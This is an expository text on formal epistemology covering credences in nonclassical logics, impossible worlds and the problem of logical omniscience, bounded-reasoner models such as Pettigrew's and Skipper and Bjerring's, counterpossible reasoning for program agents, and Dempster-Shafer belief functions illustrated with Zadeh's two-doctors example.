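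Half-truth does not meet Paris's first condition, because it introduces the value 1/2. Additivity survives, and Milne, in *Betting on Fuzzy and Many valued Propositions*, extends the betting argument to all many-valued logics in which v(A and B) + v(A or B) = v(A) + v(B). Gil Sanchez and colleagues found a complete set of axioms for the half-true reading of Kleene's tables. It consists of the second and third axioms above, c(not-A) = 1 − c(A), and the equation

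c(A) = c(B and A) + c(not-B and A) − c(A and not-A and B and not-B).

But Gil Sanchez and colleagues doubt that breaking these axioms is irrational. If a ticket on A can pay 1, 1/2 or 0, its expected value depends on the credence that A is true and the credence that A is half-true. A single number for A does not give both, so it is unclear why that number should be the ticket's fair price. They propose giving each sentence a separate credence for each status.

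Separate credences allow new bets, which can lead to new sure losses. Suppose a reasoner has credence 3/4 that A is true and 1/4 that it is false. She also has credence 1/2 that "A or not-A" is true and 1/2 that it is half-true. Ordinary tickets on both sentences have a fair price of 0.75, and with suitable credences in the other sentences her prices are coherent. But a bookmaker can sell her a bet that A is fully true for 0.75 and buy from her a bet that "A or not-A" is fully true for 0.50. If A is fully true, both bets pay. If A is half-true, neither does, and if A is false, only the bet she sold pays. She loses at least 0.25 in every case.

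### Belnap and Dunn's four values

A database may hold conflicting reports about one company and no reports about another. Nuel Belnap and J. Michael Dunn developed a four-valued logic for such information in the 1970s. It treats support for a sentence's truth separately from support for its falsity, so a sentence can be true only, false only, both (when reports conflict) or neither (when there are no reports). "Not" swaps support for truth and support for falsity. The information supports the truth of "A and B" if it supports the truth of both parts, and the falsity of "A and B" if it supports the falsity of either. It supports the truth of "A or B" if it supports the truth of either part, and the falsity of "A or B" if it supports the falsity of both.

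Let A be "the company has signed". Suppose a clerk has not yet opened the database and gives weight 0.4 to A being true only, 0.2 to both, 0.1 to neither and 0.3 to false only. If a ticket pays whenever the database supports the sentence, her credence is 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A. In general,

c(A) + c(not-A) = 1 + (weight of both) − (weight of neither).

A total of 1 therefore doesn't show that her credences are classical, since conflicts and gaps may cancel out.

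Paris's theorem applies to these tickets. The logic has no logical truths, because the database may contain no information about anything, and no contradiction entails everything, because the database may support everything. The first axiom therefore never applies, and the other two are enough.

The averaging rule still works, but the third axiom, additivity, fails if we change the bets so that a ticket pays only when the database supports a sentence and does not also support its negation. Suppose the database supports both A and its negation, but neither B nor its negation. It supports "A or B" because it supports A, and it does not support the negation of "A or B" because it has nothing against B. So a ticket on "A or B" pays 1, although tickets on A, B and "A and B" pay nothing. Belief functions, which logicians have also defined on Belnap–Dunn logic, do not require additivity.

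The clerk's bets also have to be about what the database contains. If the bookmaker settles them by telephoning the company instead, exactly one of the tickets on A and not-A pays, and the clerk loses 0.10 by buying both for 1.10.

In this logic, Pettigrew's student may doubt Peirce's law, with "if A then B" read as "not-A or B". But she must still respect every entailment the logic accepts, however long its proof. Elliott (2017), in *Impossible worlds and partial belief*, likewise argues that replacing classical logic with intuitionistic logic only exchanges one kind of omniscience for another.

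### Admitting every valuation

We can avoid logical omniscience altogether by admitting every valuation, including ones where A and B are each true but "A and B" is not. These valuations are the least constrained kind of impossible world. Jaakko Hintikka defended impossible worlds in 1975, and Veikko Rantala used them in 1982 to give a theory of knowledge without logical omniscience.

If every valuation is admissible, any credences from 0 to 1 are coherent. To prove this, we pick a threshold t uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and let the sentences with credence above t be true and all others false. The resulting valuation is admissible because every valuation is. A sentence with credence c is true exactly when t is below c, which has probability c.

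For finitely many sentences, this gives a short list of nested worlds. Suppose the credences in A, B and C are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2:

| Sentences true in the world | Weight |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0.3 |
| A | 0.2 |
| None | 0.3 |

In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella (2007) use nested worlds of this kind in a proof, and Elliott gives a similar example.

A reasoner may therefore have credence 1 in A, 1 in "if A then B" and 0 in B, by giving all her weight to a world where the first two sentences are true and B is not. If she buys tickets on A and "if A then B" for 1 each and gives away a ticket on B, she breaks even in that world. But she loses at least 1 in every possible world, including the actual one, where a real bookmaker settles bets. She counts as coherent in this model only because its definition of incoherence requires the bookmaker to have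 a guaranteed profit in impossible worlds too.

The credences also don't determine how the woman at Cole's lecture learns. She has credence 0.02 that 2^67−1 is prime and 0.90 that Cole's product is correct. With nested worlds, she gives weight 0.02 to both sentences being true, 0.88 to only the product being correct and 0.10 to neither. If she checks the multiplication and conditions on the result, her credence that the number is prime rises to 0.02/0.90, or about 0.022. In the local algebra the same step lowers it to 0, and the least restricted impossible worlds allow either result.

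### Halpern and Pucella's comparison

Halpern and Pucella compare impossible worlds with three other ways to describe an agent who does not know every consequence of what it knows:

- *Syntactic.* The model lists the sentences the agent knows.
- *Awareness.* The agent knows A if A is true in every world it considers possible and it is also aware of A.
- *Algorithmic knowledge.* The agent knows A if its algorithm answers "yes" when asked about A.
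- *Impossible worlds.* The agent knows A if A is true in every world it considers possible, and these may include impossible worlds.

Earlier work showed that the four approaches are equally expressive, since each can describe an agent that knows exactly the sentences on any finite list, even an inconsistent one. For the awareness approach, the proof uses an agent that considers no world possible. Every sentence is then trivially true in all the worlds the agent considers possible, so the agent knows exactly the sentences it is aware of.

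This equivalence fails once probabilities are added, because the total weight of 1 has to go to at least one world. In the awareness approach, those worlds are all logically possible, so the agent can no longer know inconsistent sentences, equivalent sentences always have the same probability, and the probabilities of A and not-A add up to 1. Awareness limits what the agent knows but does not change the probabilities. With impossible worlds, the only constraint on probabilities is that they lie between 0 and 1. Halpern and Pucella leave the other two approaches out of this comparison because their accounts of knowledge do not depend on which worlds the agent considers possible.

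Reasoning about the agent remains hard despite the greater freedom. Deciding whether a set of claims about the agent's knowledge and probabilities can all be true is NP-complete in both the awareness and the impossible-worlds approaches. The problem is at least as hard as classical satisfiability because the claims can include ordinary propositional formulas about the actual world.

Halpern and Pucella prefer impossible worlds for modeling someone who wonders whether a number is prime. She considers a world where it is prime and a world where it is composite, and one of them is impossible. An awareness model could use a single world with the right answer and make her unaware of that answer, but then she would not really be considering both answers.

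They also explain where the impossible worlds come from. Someone who understands multiplication can hardly picture in full detail a world where a composite number has no factors, so they suppose that she describes her worlds only in outline. For k numbers, she considers all 2^k ways of labelling them prime or composite, without working out the multiplication in each. A simple test then removes the obviously impossible worlds, such as those where 3 is composite. As she calculates further, stricter tests remove more. For the 55 prime exponents up to 257, Mersenne would have started with 2^55 worlds, or about 36 million billion. Each of these worlds still obeys propositional logic, so the model describes his ignorance of arithmetic but not the student's doubts about Peirce's law.

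### Elliott's objection

Elliott objects that unrestricted impossible worlds give a reasoner far too many beliefs. Ordinary probability assigns numbers to a Boolean algebra of sets of worlds, so if it assigns one to the set of worlds where "roses are red" is true, it also assigns one to the complement, the set of worlds where that sentence is not true. With unrestricted impossible worlds, the complement is not the set where "roses are not red" is true, because some worlds make both sentences true and others make neither true. No other sentence is true at exactly the worlds in the complement either. Elliott assumes that a suitable language could express everything the reasoner believes, so the reasoner's credence in the complement doesn't seem to be a credence in anything she could believe.

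Likewise, the worlds where A and B are both true are not the worlds where "A and B" is true. A toy language of four sentences has 16 valuations and 65,536 sets of valuations, but only four of these sets correspond to sentences.

One reply is that some beliefs can't be expressed. Perhaps no language can fully capture what an experience is like, for example. Elliott seems right to answer that such cases are rare and special, whereas under the model, anyone with an opinion about roses would have an inexpressible belief.

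Another reply is to assign credences only to the sets that correspond to sentences. Elliott objects that the weights on worlds then become a complicated way of writing down a list of credences. The threshold proof supports the objection, since it turns any list of credences into weights. Elliott also points out that many theorems that derive numerical credences from preferences or comparisons of likelihood need a Boolean algebra. That matters less if we measure credences directly by betting prices, although those prices also have problems in nonclassical settings.

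We could also keep the whole algebra without treating every number assigned to its sets as a degree of belief. Elliott considers reading the number for a complement as a degree of rejection, but observes that this does not explain the numbers for intersections and unions. Conditional bets suggest a better answer. Suppose a bookmaker sells a ticket on A and refunds its price if B is not true. The ticket's fair price is the weight of the worlds where A and B are both true, divided by the weight of the worlds where B is true. The weight of the intersection therefore describes how the reasoner would bet on A if she learned B, even if no sentence expresses the intersection. This helps explain the inexpressible sets, but it does not restrict the weights she may choose.

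Elliott prefers to keep ordinary probability over possible worlds and accept its strong demands, partly because people may be closer to coherent than they seem. But that approach doesn't describe Mersenne's uncertainty about whether 2^67−1 is prime.

Restricting the worlds so that every set in the algebra corresponds to a sentence also has a drawback. Elliott assumes only that any three consistent sentences are true together in some world where neither their direct negations nor any sentences they directly negate are true. The sentence for the complement of A's set must then be logically equivalent to not-A, and the sentence for the intersection of A's and B's sets must be equivalent to "A and B". The natural choices are not-A and "A and B" themselves, but then every world obeys classical logic for "and" and "not". The reasoner is again omniscient about every sentence built from those two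 words, which are enough to express all of propositional logic. A model of a competent but limited reasoner therefore needs some other restriction on impossible worlds.

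## Impossible worlds for reasoners who are competent but limited

The obvious restriction excludes only the worlds that a competent person would dismiss at once. Pettigrew's student could then consider a world where Peirce's law fails, but not one where it is both raining and not raining. David Lewis drew this distinction in a letter to the logician Graham Priest, writing that he reasoned about subtly impossible situations and rejected suppositions that led to blatant impossibilities, but did not understand how to tell the two apart. Bjerring proves in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* that if every world settles every question, no world is subtly impossible.

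### Bjerring's argument

Bjerring treats a world as the set of sentences that are true in it. The only logical words are "not" and "if … then", which are enough to define "and" and "or". A world is complete if it contains A or not-A for every sentence A. An inconsistency is blatant if a reasoner can reach a contradiction, meaning a pair A and not-A, by applying a rule of inference at most once, and it is subtle otherwise.

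The argument uses modus ponens and a rule that derives both A and not-B from "not (if A then B)". The second rule is valid because "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false.

Peirce's law makes a good test. Let X be "if (if p then q) then p", so that the law is "if X then p". Suppose a complete world contains the negation of the law. We can try to fill in the rest of the world without creating a blatant contradiction:

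1. The world must contain X or not-X. The negated law yields X in one step, so not-X would be a blatant contradiction. The world therefore contains X.
2. The negated law also yields not-p in one step, so the world contains not-p.
3. The world must contain "if p then q" or its negation. If it contains "if p then q", then modus ponens with X gives p. If it contains the negation, the rule for negated conditionals gives p. Either way, p contradicts not-p.

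The same thing happens in every impossible complete world. A set of sentences is consistent if it meets two conditions for all A and B:

- It contains exactly one of A and not-A.
- It contains "if A then B" exactly when it lacks A or contains B.

To see this, we can make the basic sentences in the set true and all other basic sentences false. Working up from shorter sentences to longer ones, we can then use the two conditions to show that every sentence in the set is true.

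An impossible world must therefore break one of the conditions. If a complete world breaks the first, it contains both A and not-A. If it breaks the second, it may contain A and "if A then B" but lack B. It then contains not-B, and modus ponens gives a contradiction. Otherwise, it lacks "if A then B" even though it lacks A or contains B. It then contains the negated conditional, which implies both A and not-B, but the world also contains not-A or B. Every impossible complete world thus contains a blatant contradiction, so excluding complete worlds with blatant contradictions leaves only the possible ones.

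### What the argument assumes

The details of the rules matter little. If deriving both parts of a negated conditional took two or three steps, every impossible world would yield a contradiction in a few steps instead of one. Bjerring expects similar results for logics stronger than propositional logic.

Completeness matters more. Suppose a world contains these five sentences:

- The river is high.
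- If the river is high, the bridge is closed.
- If the bridge is closed, the ferry is full.
- If the ferry is full, Ana is late.
- Ana is not late.

Finding the contradiction takes three steps with modus ponens alone. A complete world must also specify whether the bridge is closed and whether the ferry is full, and every combination creates a one-step contradiction somewhere in the chain. A partial world can leave both unspecified, so its inconsistency can remain subtle.

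But partial worlds cannot meet the stronger requirement that they contain every simple consequence of their contents. We would have to add to this world that the bridge is closed, then that the ferry is full, then that Ana is late. Elga and Rayo found the same problem for credences. Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, found it for beliefs, whether or not we describe those beliefs with worlds.

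Partial worlds also raise the question of how much they may leave out. A world might contain "A and B" but neither A nor its negation. Bjerring notes that a minimally rational person would seem able to rule this world out, but if we exclude every world with a gap that one inference could fill, the remaining worlds are closed under any chain of such inferences.

Mark Jago accepts that every limited reasoner misses some trivial consequence of her beliefs, but argues that it is never determinate which one, so nobody could rationally accuse her of a particular oversight. This lets her still count as competent, but it doesn't help predict whether she will draw a particular conclusion.

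### Hacking's personal possibilities

In Hacking's 1967 proposal, the person's own thinking determines the worlds. Something is possible for her if she has not ruled it out, given what she has observed and worked out. Hacking did not require closure, even under modus ponens, because he saw that requiring it leads back towards omniscience.

Hacking's theory seems to excuse people from thinking at all. Hacking replied that a bookmaker who knows no more than they do might still exploit them. Ellery Eells objected in 1985 that if a person is unaware of an incoherence in her credences, such a bookmaker is unaware of it too, so she counts as rational as long as she stays unaware. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, agree with Eells that Hacking's theory does not describe competence.

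Pettigrew develops Hacking's idea into rules for credence, learning and inquiry. At any time, a person's credences must be a weighted average of the valuations that belong to the worlds she has not ruled out. Take three sentences A, B and C, where C is in fact "A or B". As she works out how they are related, the rule allows less:

| What she has worked out | Worlds left | Credences allowed |
|---|---|---|
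| Nothing | 8 | Any from 0 to 1 |
| C is "A or B" | 4 | c(C) is at least c(A) and c(B), and at most c(A) + c(B) |
| A and B also exclude each other | 3 | c(C) = c(A) + c(B) |

The ordinary probability axioms therefore apply again as the reasoner learns the logic behind them. As in the liberal version of Gaifman's theory, a bookmaker who can rule out only the worlds she can rule out cannot guarantee a profit against her.

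### Pettigrew's rule for logical learning

A person can learn that a sentence she has already considered is true, or she can rule out worlds without having a sentence that expresses what she has learned, as when she first sees what C means. Pettigrew's theory needs both kinds of learning. Garber's physicists, for example, could not raise their credence in general relativity just by excluding the worlds where it is true and Mercury's orbit is different, because those worlds already had weight 0. They had to learn a separate sentence about entailment.

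The rule for both kinds of learning is to find weights that produce the present credences, remove the excluded worlds and rescale the other weights. Pettigrew calls this superconditioning. Suppose a person knows that C is "A or B" and has credences of 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in C. Only one set of weights fits:

| World | Weight before | Weight after learning that A and B are not both true |
|---|---|---|
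| A and B both true | 2/12 | 0 |
| Only A true | 1/12 | 1/10 |
| Only B true | 6/12 | 6/10 |
| Neither true | 3/12 | 3/10 |

Her credences become 1/10 in A, 3/5 in B and 7/10 in C. If no set of weights fits the way she plans to learn, a bookmaker can combine bets made before and after the lesson so that she loses money overall in every world she had not ruled out.

The rule gives less guidance when several sets of weights fit her credences. Suppose she has credence 1/2 in each of the sentences A, B and C, and does not yet know what C means. She might give weight 1/2 to the world where all three are true and 1/2 to the world where all three are false. Learning that C is "A or B" then leaves her credences unchanged. Or she might give 1/2 to the world where A and C are true and B is false, and 1/2 to the world where only B is true. The same discovery then excludes the second world and makes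 her certain of A. The rule permits both plans, although her initial credences are the same.

### When logical ignorance is irrational

Pettigrew uses a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good to answer the charge that this theory excuses laziness. If getting information takes no time or effort, a person never expects to make worse decisions by conditioning on it, and she expects to make better ones if it might change her decision. Reasoning does take time and effort, so she ought to do it when the expected improvement outweighs them.

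Suppose someone has credence 0.02 that 2^67−1 is prime and can pay $10 for a ticket worth $100 if it is. The ticket is worth only $2 to her, so she declines. If she could learn the answer first, she would buy the ticket in the 2% of cases where the number is prime, and gain $90. The answer is therefore worth $1.80 to her, and she should do the calculation only if it costs less than that. By the same test, it is irrational for a logic teacher to doubt a law she could derive in seconds, while a beginner who would need an hour may be excused. The test avoids Lewis's problem because it doesn't require a general boundary between subtle and blatant contradictions.

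However, the test is too lenient when her credences fit several sets of weights, because Pettigrew faults her only if reasoning is worth the effort under all of them. In the example with three credences of 1/2, one set gives positive weight only to worlds where all three sentences are true or all three are false. Under those weights, she expects to gain nothing from learning what C means. The test therefore allows her not to read a three-word sentence, however much money depends on it.

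Pettigrew also uses Good's theorem to recover logical omniscience for agents without limits on computation or memory. Since reasoning takes them no effort, they should work out all of logic, but they may remain ignorant of facts that are hard to observe. This seems right for an agent with an open mind. An agent that is certain of a logical falsehood is a harder case, because it gives no credence to any result that would change its mind, and so expects no benefit from checking, even when checking is effortless.

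### Who excludes the worlds?

One objection to Pettigrew's theory is that it still requires a limited form of omniscience. A sentence might be true in every world a person has not ruled out, and the theory requires her to be certain of it even if she hasn't noticed this. Pettigrew replies that the person would notice, because she alone rules out worlds, through her own thinking and experience.

The example of the clerk with the four memos suggests otherwise. Suppose she rules out the worlds in which a memo is false as soon as she reads it. The first three memos state that A=B, B=C and C=D, which leaves two of the 16 worlds. A and D have the same answer in both, so she ought to be certain that D=A. But she never compares the memos, so she does not know that this follows. The fourth memo contradicts D=A, so once she reads it she has no worlds left and no credences can satisfy the rule.

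With four companies, she could list all 16 worlds and cross out the ones the memos rule out. With 60 companies there are more than a billion billion worlds, and if the memos can make any combination of claims, even deciding whether any world is left is NP-complete. The theory assumes that the worlds have already been excluded. Pettigrew grants that it does not explain how reasoning excludes them, and suggests that Skipper and Bjerring's model could.

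### Counting steps of inference

Skipper and Bjerring put no restrictions on impossible worlds and represent competence as the ability to move from one state of belief to another. A reasoner has a set of inference rules and a number of steps, n. The model uses three definitions:

- *n-entailment.* A set of sentences n-entails A if she can derive A from it by applying her rules at most n times.
- *n-expansion.* An n-expansion of an impossible world keeps every sentence in the world and may add sentences that the world n-entails. A possible world already contains all its consequences, so it is its own only expansion.
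- *n-step reasoning.* She replaces each world she considers possible with one of its n-expansions. The new world keeps the old one's weight.

The reasoner's credence in a sentence is the total weight of the worlds that contain it. If A n-entails B and she has credence x in A, then some n-step process gives her a credence of at least x in B. She can also become certain of any tautology she can prove in n steps. Before she reasons, her credences need not respect any entailment.

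To see how this works, suppose someone is thinking about Ana's journey and modus ponens is her only rule. Her three worlds all contain the three conditionals about the river, bridge and ferry, but none says whether the bridge is closed or the ferry is full. They differ as follows:

| World | Weight | River | Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | High | Late |
| 2 | 0.6 | High | Not late |
| 3 | 0.1 | Not high | Not late |

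Her credence is 0.9 that the river is high and 0.3 that Ana is late. With one step, she can add "the bridge is closed" to worlds 1 and 2, so her credence in that sentence is 0.9. With a second step, she can do the same for "the ferry is full". Her credence that Ana is late is still 0.3, because that conclusion takes three steps to reach. With a third step, she can add "Ana is late" to world 2, and her credence in it rises to 0.9.

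World 2 now contains both "Ana is late" and "Ana is not late". Since expansions never remove a sentence or a world, her credence that Ana is not late stays at 0.7, and the two credences add to 1.6. A bookmaker can sell her both tickets for 1.60 and pay back only 1. Bjerring and Skipper leave open how a reasoner should respond to a contradiction. The natural remedy is Pettigrew's rule, which would remove world 2 and rescale the others. Her credences that the river is high and that Ana is late would then both be 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

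A limit on steps also fails to protect her from bookmakers who can take fewer steps than she can. After two steps, she has credence 0.9 that the ferry is full, 0.3 that Ana is late, and 1 that Ana is late if the ferry is full. A bookmaker who can take only one step will sell her a ticket on the ferry for 0.90 and buy one on Ana from her for 0.30. If the conditional is true, she loses at least 0.60. She could avoid the loss by taking one more step, but then she would no longer be a two-step reasoner. Steps add up in this model, so two rounds of two-step reasoning can take her as far as one round of four.

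The theory also doesn't explain how she finds the right steps. It requires only that some sequence of n inferences leads to the conclusion. If ten inferences are available at each stage, there are 1,000 sequences of three, and most of them probably don't lead to anything useful. Francesco Berto and Jago object that the model describes what people can infer but not what they should. Skipper and Bjerring reply that someone who drew every available inference would fill her mind with trivialities, and that a formal theory need not select the useful ones. That reply is reasonable for a description of people, but the designer of a bounded agent has to select inferences somehow. Pettigrew's comparison of benefits and drawbacks is one way to do it.

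Omniscience remains a limiting case, in the sense that a reasoner can derive every consequence of her beliefs if the rules are complete and n has no bound. The model does not require her to derive them, however.

### Perceived implications

We usually can't observe which worlds a person has ruled out, but *Failures of Contingent Thinking* (Piermont and Zuazo-Garin, 2026) shows how to infer them from the person's choices. Suppose one ticket pays if 2^66 × (2^67−1) is perfect, and another pays if that number is perfect or 2^67−1 is prime. Someone who knows Euclid's theorem is indifferent between them, because the second ticket never pays when the first doesn't. Someone who doesn't know the theorem may prefer the second.

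In general, a person perceives that A implies B if adding A to a ticket's winning conditions never matters to her when B is already among them, whatever the other conditions are. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin prove that if her preferences between tickets are transitive, and she finds every ticket as good as itself, then some set of states represents all the implications she perceives. Each statement is true in some of these states, and B is true in every state where A is true exactly when she perceives that A implies B. The states need not obey classical logic. If there are finitely many statements, there is a smallest set of states that explains her choices and a largest set that is consistent with them.

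Piermont and Zuazo-Garin apply the method to a voting experiment adapted from one by Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa. The correct answer is red or blue with equal probability. A subject sees a signal that is right two-thirds of the time, then casts one of three votes. Two computers cast the others, and their votes depend on the correct answer. If the answer is red, both computers vote red. If it is blue, each votes blue with probability 2/3 and red otherwise. The subject wins $20 if the majority is right. Her vote matters only when the computers disagree, which happens only when the answer is blue, so she should always vote blue. About 80% of subjects failed to vote strategically even after 40 rounds. One explanation is that they didn't perceive that "my vote decides the outcome" implies "the answer is blue".

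A person can correct such a mistake without discarding any states. When she realises that A implies B, she can instead count B as true in the states where she had accepted A alone. This gives different credences from Pettigrew's rule. Suppose the bettor who has not read Euclid has credence 0.9 that 2^67−1 is prime (A) and 0.5 that the larger number is perfect (B), with these weights:

| State | Weight |
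|---|---|
| A and B | 0.45 |
| A only | 0.45 |
| B only | 0.05 |
| Neither | 0.05 |

If she learns Euclid's theorem and removes the "A only" state, her credence in A falls to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, and her credence in B rises to about 0.91. If she keeps the state and its weight but counts B as true there, her credence in A stays at 0.9 and her credence in B rises to 0.95. The first method seems better if she had reasons to doubt B, because those reasons now count against A too, while the second seems better if she had never connected A and B.

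The method is laborious to apply. With 20 statements, fully testing whether someone perceives a single implication requires 262,144 pairs of tickets, one for each combination of the other 18 statements as additional winning conditions. The conditions on her preferences also do not protect her from bettors who know no more than she does. They allow her to prefer a ticket with fewer ways to win, so she might pay a bookmaker to remove one of her winning conditions.

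Transitive preferences also bring back part of the original dilemma. Suppose she perceives that A implies B and that B implies C. Given any ticket that pays if C is true, she doesn't care if we add B, or if we then add A. She also doesn't care if we add B to a ticket that already includes A, because that ticket still pays if C is true. The ticket with only A added is therefore as good to her as the original, so she perceives that A implies C. If she perceives that a high river closes the bridge, that a closed bridge fills the ferry and that a full ferry makes Ana late, she must perceive that a high river makes Ana late. The model can't describe someone who sees every step and misses the conclusion, though it can describe someone who misses a step. The economics paper *Hypothetical Expected Utility* (2021) models the opposite mistake, in which the agent perceives too many implications.

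### Actions that an agent will provably not take

Impossible worlds are also useful in decision-making. An agent that compares its options has to ask what would happen if it took each one. If the agent is a deterministic program that knows its own code and inputs, it may be able to prove that it will not take some of them. This impossibility is stronger than the everyday kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* gives the example of a driver in a Paris traffic jam who cannot reach the airport in time, but could with a science-fiction transporter. No technology would let a program return an output that its code and inputs rule out.

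The ordinary conditional does not help here, because it is true whenever its first part is false. Suppose a program chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note and provably takes the $5. Then "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" and "if it takes the $10, it gets a million" are both true. Demski and Garrabrant describe how this can mislead an agent that looks for proofs about its options. The agent may prove that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing, then take the $5 for that reason, and so make the conditional true.

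The agent needs a counterfactual, a statement about what would happen if it did something else. On the standard account, a counterfactual is true if its second part holds in the worlds most similar to ours where its first part is true. If the first part is true in no possible world, every counterfactual that begins with it counts as true. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, illustrates this with whales, which presumably could not have been fish. On the standard account, "If whales were fish, their behaviour would be different" and "If whales were fish, their behaviour would be exactly the same" are therefore both true.

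Nolan (1997), in *Impossible Worlds*, compares impossible worlds as well as possible ones, so some counterfactuals with impossible antecedents can be false. "If the program took the $10, it would get nothing" is false if the most similar impossible worlds where the program takes the note are ones where it has $10. Kocurek and Jerzak, in *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals*, propose that such statements change the interpretation of the logical words. Like Elga and Rayo's treatment of Mersenne, this seems to turn a question that isn't about language into one that is. The agent wants to know what it would get if it acted differently, regardless of what "not" might have meant.

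The result now depends on which impossible worlds are most similar to the actual one, and the original dilemma applies to them too. If each world contains all the simple consequences of its sentences, then the world where the program takes the $10 contains a contradiction and therefore, in classical logic, every sentence. If the worlds follow no rules, the $10 note might not be worth $10 in that world.

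The models of limited reasoning do not solve this problem. Pettigrew's reasoner can condition on taking the $10 only until she rules it out, so better reasoning removes the worlds she needs to compare her options. Skipper and Bjerring's reasoner could stop before she reached a contradiction, but her estimate of an action's value might then depend on how many steps she took.

The choice of worlds can also change the decision. Suppose a second computer runs the same program on the same input, and each computer receives $10 only if both choose the $10 note. If both would otherwise take the $5, then in an impossible world where only the first computer's output changes, it chooses the $10 and receives nothing. In an impossible world where the program's output changes, both computers choose the $10 and each receives it. The first world alters fewer outputs, but the second preserves the fact that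 identical programs behave identically.

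## Dempster-Shafer belief functions

A credence of 0.5 in an event may mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is no evidence. Belief functions distinguish these cases by giving each event a range instead of a single number. Arthur Dempster introduced the mathematics in 1967, and Glenn Shafer developed it into a general theory of evidence in 1976. *Introduction to belief functions* (Pichon, 2025) lists applications in medicine, defence and finance.

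### Mass, belief and plausibility

We start with a list of possible answers, exactly one of which is true. An event is a set of these answers. An ordinary probability distribution divides a total weight of 1 among the single answers. A mass function m divides it among sets of answers and gives nothing to the empty set. The mass of a set measures the evidence that the true answer is in the set, where that evidence does not favour any smaller part of it. Two numbers then describe each event A:

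- *Belief*, Bel(A), is the total mass of the sets that lie inside A.
- *Plausibility*, Pl(A), is the total mass of the sets that overlap A. It equals 1 − Bel(not-A).

*Epistemic Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) gives the example of a patient who has flu, a cold or an allergy. The evidence puts mass 0.5 on flu, 0.2 on allergy and 0.3 on the set "flu or cold". Belief is therefore 0.5 in flu, 0 in a cold and 0.8 in "flu or cold". Under ordinary probability, the value for "flu or cold" would be the sum of the values for flu and a cold, which is 0.5 here. The plausibility of flu is 0.8 and that of a cold is 0.3. If all the mass were on single answers, belief and plausibility would be equal and would form an ordinary probability.

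Now suppose a witness who is reliable with probability 0.8 reports A. If she is reliable, A is true. If she is not, her report gives no evidence about A, since an unreliable witness may still happen to be right. So A gets mass 0.8, and the set containing both A and not-A gets 0.2. Belief in A is 0.8, belief in not-A is 0, and the plausibility of A is 1. To give A a single probability, we would also have to judge how likely A is if she is unreliable.

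### Dempster's rule of combination

Dempster's rule combines independent pieces of evidence. We pair each set from one mass function with each set from the other, multiply their masses and assign the product to the intersection of the two sets. If the sets don't overlap, we discard the product. Finally, we rescale the remaining masses so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a second witness, reliable with probability 0.7, also reports A. The reports fail to establish A only if both witnesses are unreliable, which has probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Belief in A therefore rises to 0.94. If the second witness reports not-A instead, there are four cases:

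| First witness | Second witness | Probability | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Reliable | 0.56 | A contradiction |
| Reliable | Unreliable | 0.24 | A |
| Unreliable | Reliable | 0.14 | not-A |
| Unreliable | Unreliable | 0.06 | Nothing |

The first case is impossible, so we discard it and divide the probabilities of the others by 0.44. This leaves about 0.55 for A, 0.32 for not-A and 0.14 uncommitted.

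We can combine the evidence in any order, but the pieces of evidence must be independent. If the second witness only repeated what the first had told her, the figure of 0.94 would be too high.

### Zadeh's two doctors

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule is in Zadeh's *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986). Two doctors examine a patient. One assigns belief 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, and the other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. They agree only on the tumour, which gets 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999 and rescales, so belief in the tumour becomes 1, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

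One reply is to accept the result. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (Bílková, Frittella et al., 2022) explains that it makes sense if the doctors are infallible, since the first has ruled out concussion and the second meningitis, so only the tumour remains. A Bayesian who began with equal probabilities and treated the doctors' numbers as likelihoods would reach the same conclusion, because all the masses are on single diseases. But the result depends heavily on the two zeros. If each doctor moves 0.0001 of mass from the favoured disease to the excluded one, belief in the tumour falls from 1 to about 0.34.

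Shafer's remedy is to discount the doctors' opinions before combining them. If each doctor is reliable with probability 0.9, we multiply their masses by 0.9 and leave 0.1 uncommitted. Dempster's rule then gives about 0.47 each to meningitis and concussion and 0.01 to the tumour, and leaves 0.05 uncommitted.

Others keep the doctors' numbers and change what happens to the conflicting mass:

| Rule | Where the conflicting mass goes | Result |
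|---|---|---|
| Yager | To the set of all answers | 0.9999 uncommitted |
| Smets | To the empty set, as a measure of conflict | 0.9999 on the empty set |
| Dubois and Prade | To the union of the two sets | 0.98 on "meningitis or concussion" |

In all three, the tumour keeps a mass of only 0.0001. The R Project's software tutorial *Zadeh Example* uses Dempster's rule but gets a realistic result by describing the problem as a small network of related variables. Its result matches that of a rule that always takes unions, which for these doctors agrees with Dubois and Prade's rule.

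Tchamova and Dezert (2012), in *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination*, object that one source can have "dictatorial power" over another. Suppose one doctor gives meningitis 0.6 and "meningitis or tumour" 0.4, while another gives concussion 0.9 and "meningitis or tumour" 0.1. The rule returns the first doctor's opinion unchanged. With Han, they also built an electronic circuit to combine two sources as in Zadeh's example, and concluded that its behaviour invalidates the rule. That seems too strong, since a circuit can show only that the rule doesn't suit sources like the ones they built. Daniel, in *Several Notes on Belief Combination*, defends the rule for sources that are independent and reliable. Real doctors are rarely reliable about everything they exclude, so discounting seems the best reply, because it accounts for the doubt about each doctor before anyone knows whether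 they disagree.

### Belief as an inner measure

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern interpret belief using an ordinary probability that covers only some events. The inner measure of an event A is the largest probability of any covered event that entails A. In the single-witness case, "she is reliable" has probability 0.8, but A has no assigned probability. Given her report, her being reliable entails A, and no event with positive probability entails not-A. The inner measures of A and not-A are therefore 0.8 and 0, the same values as before.

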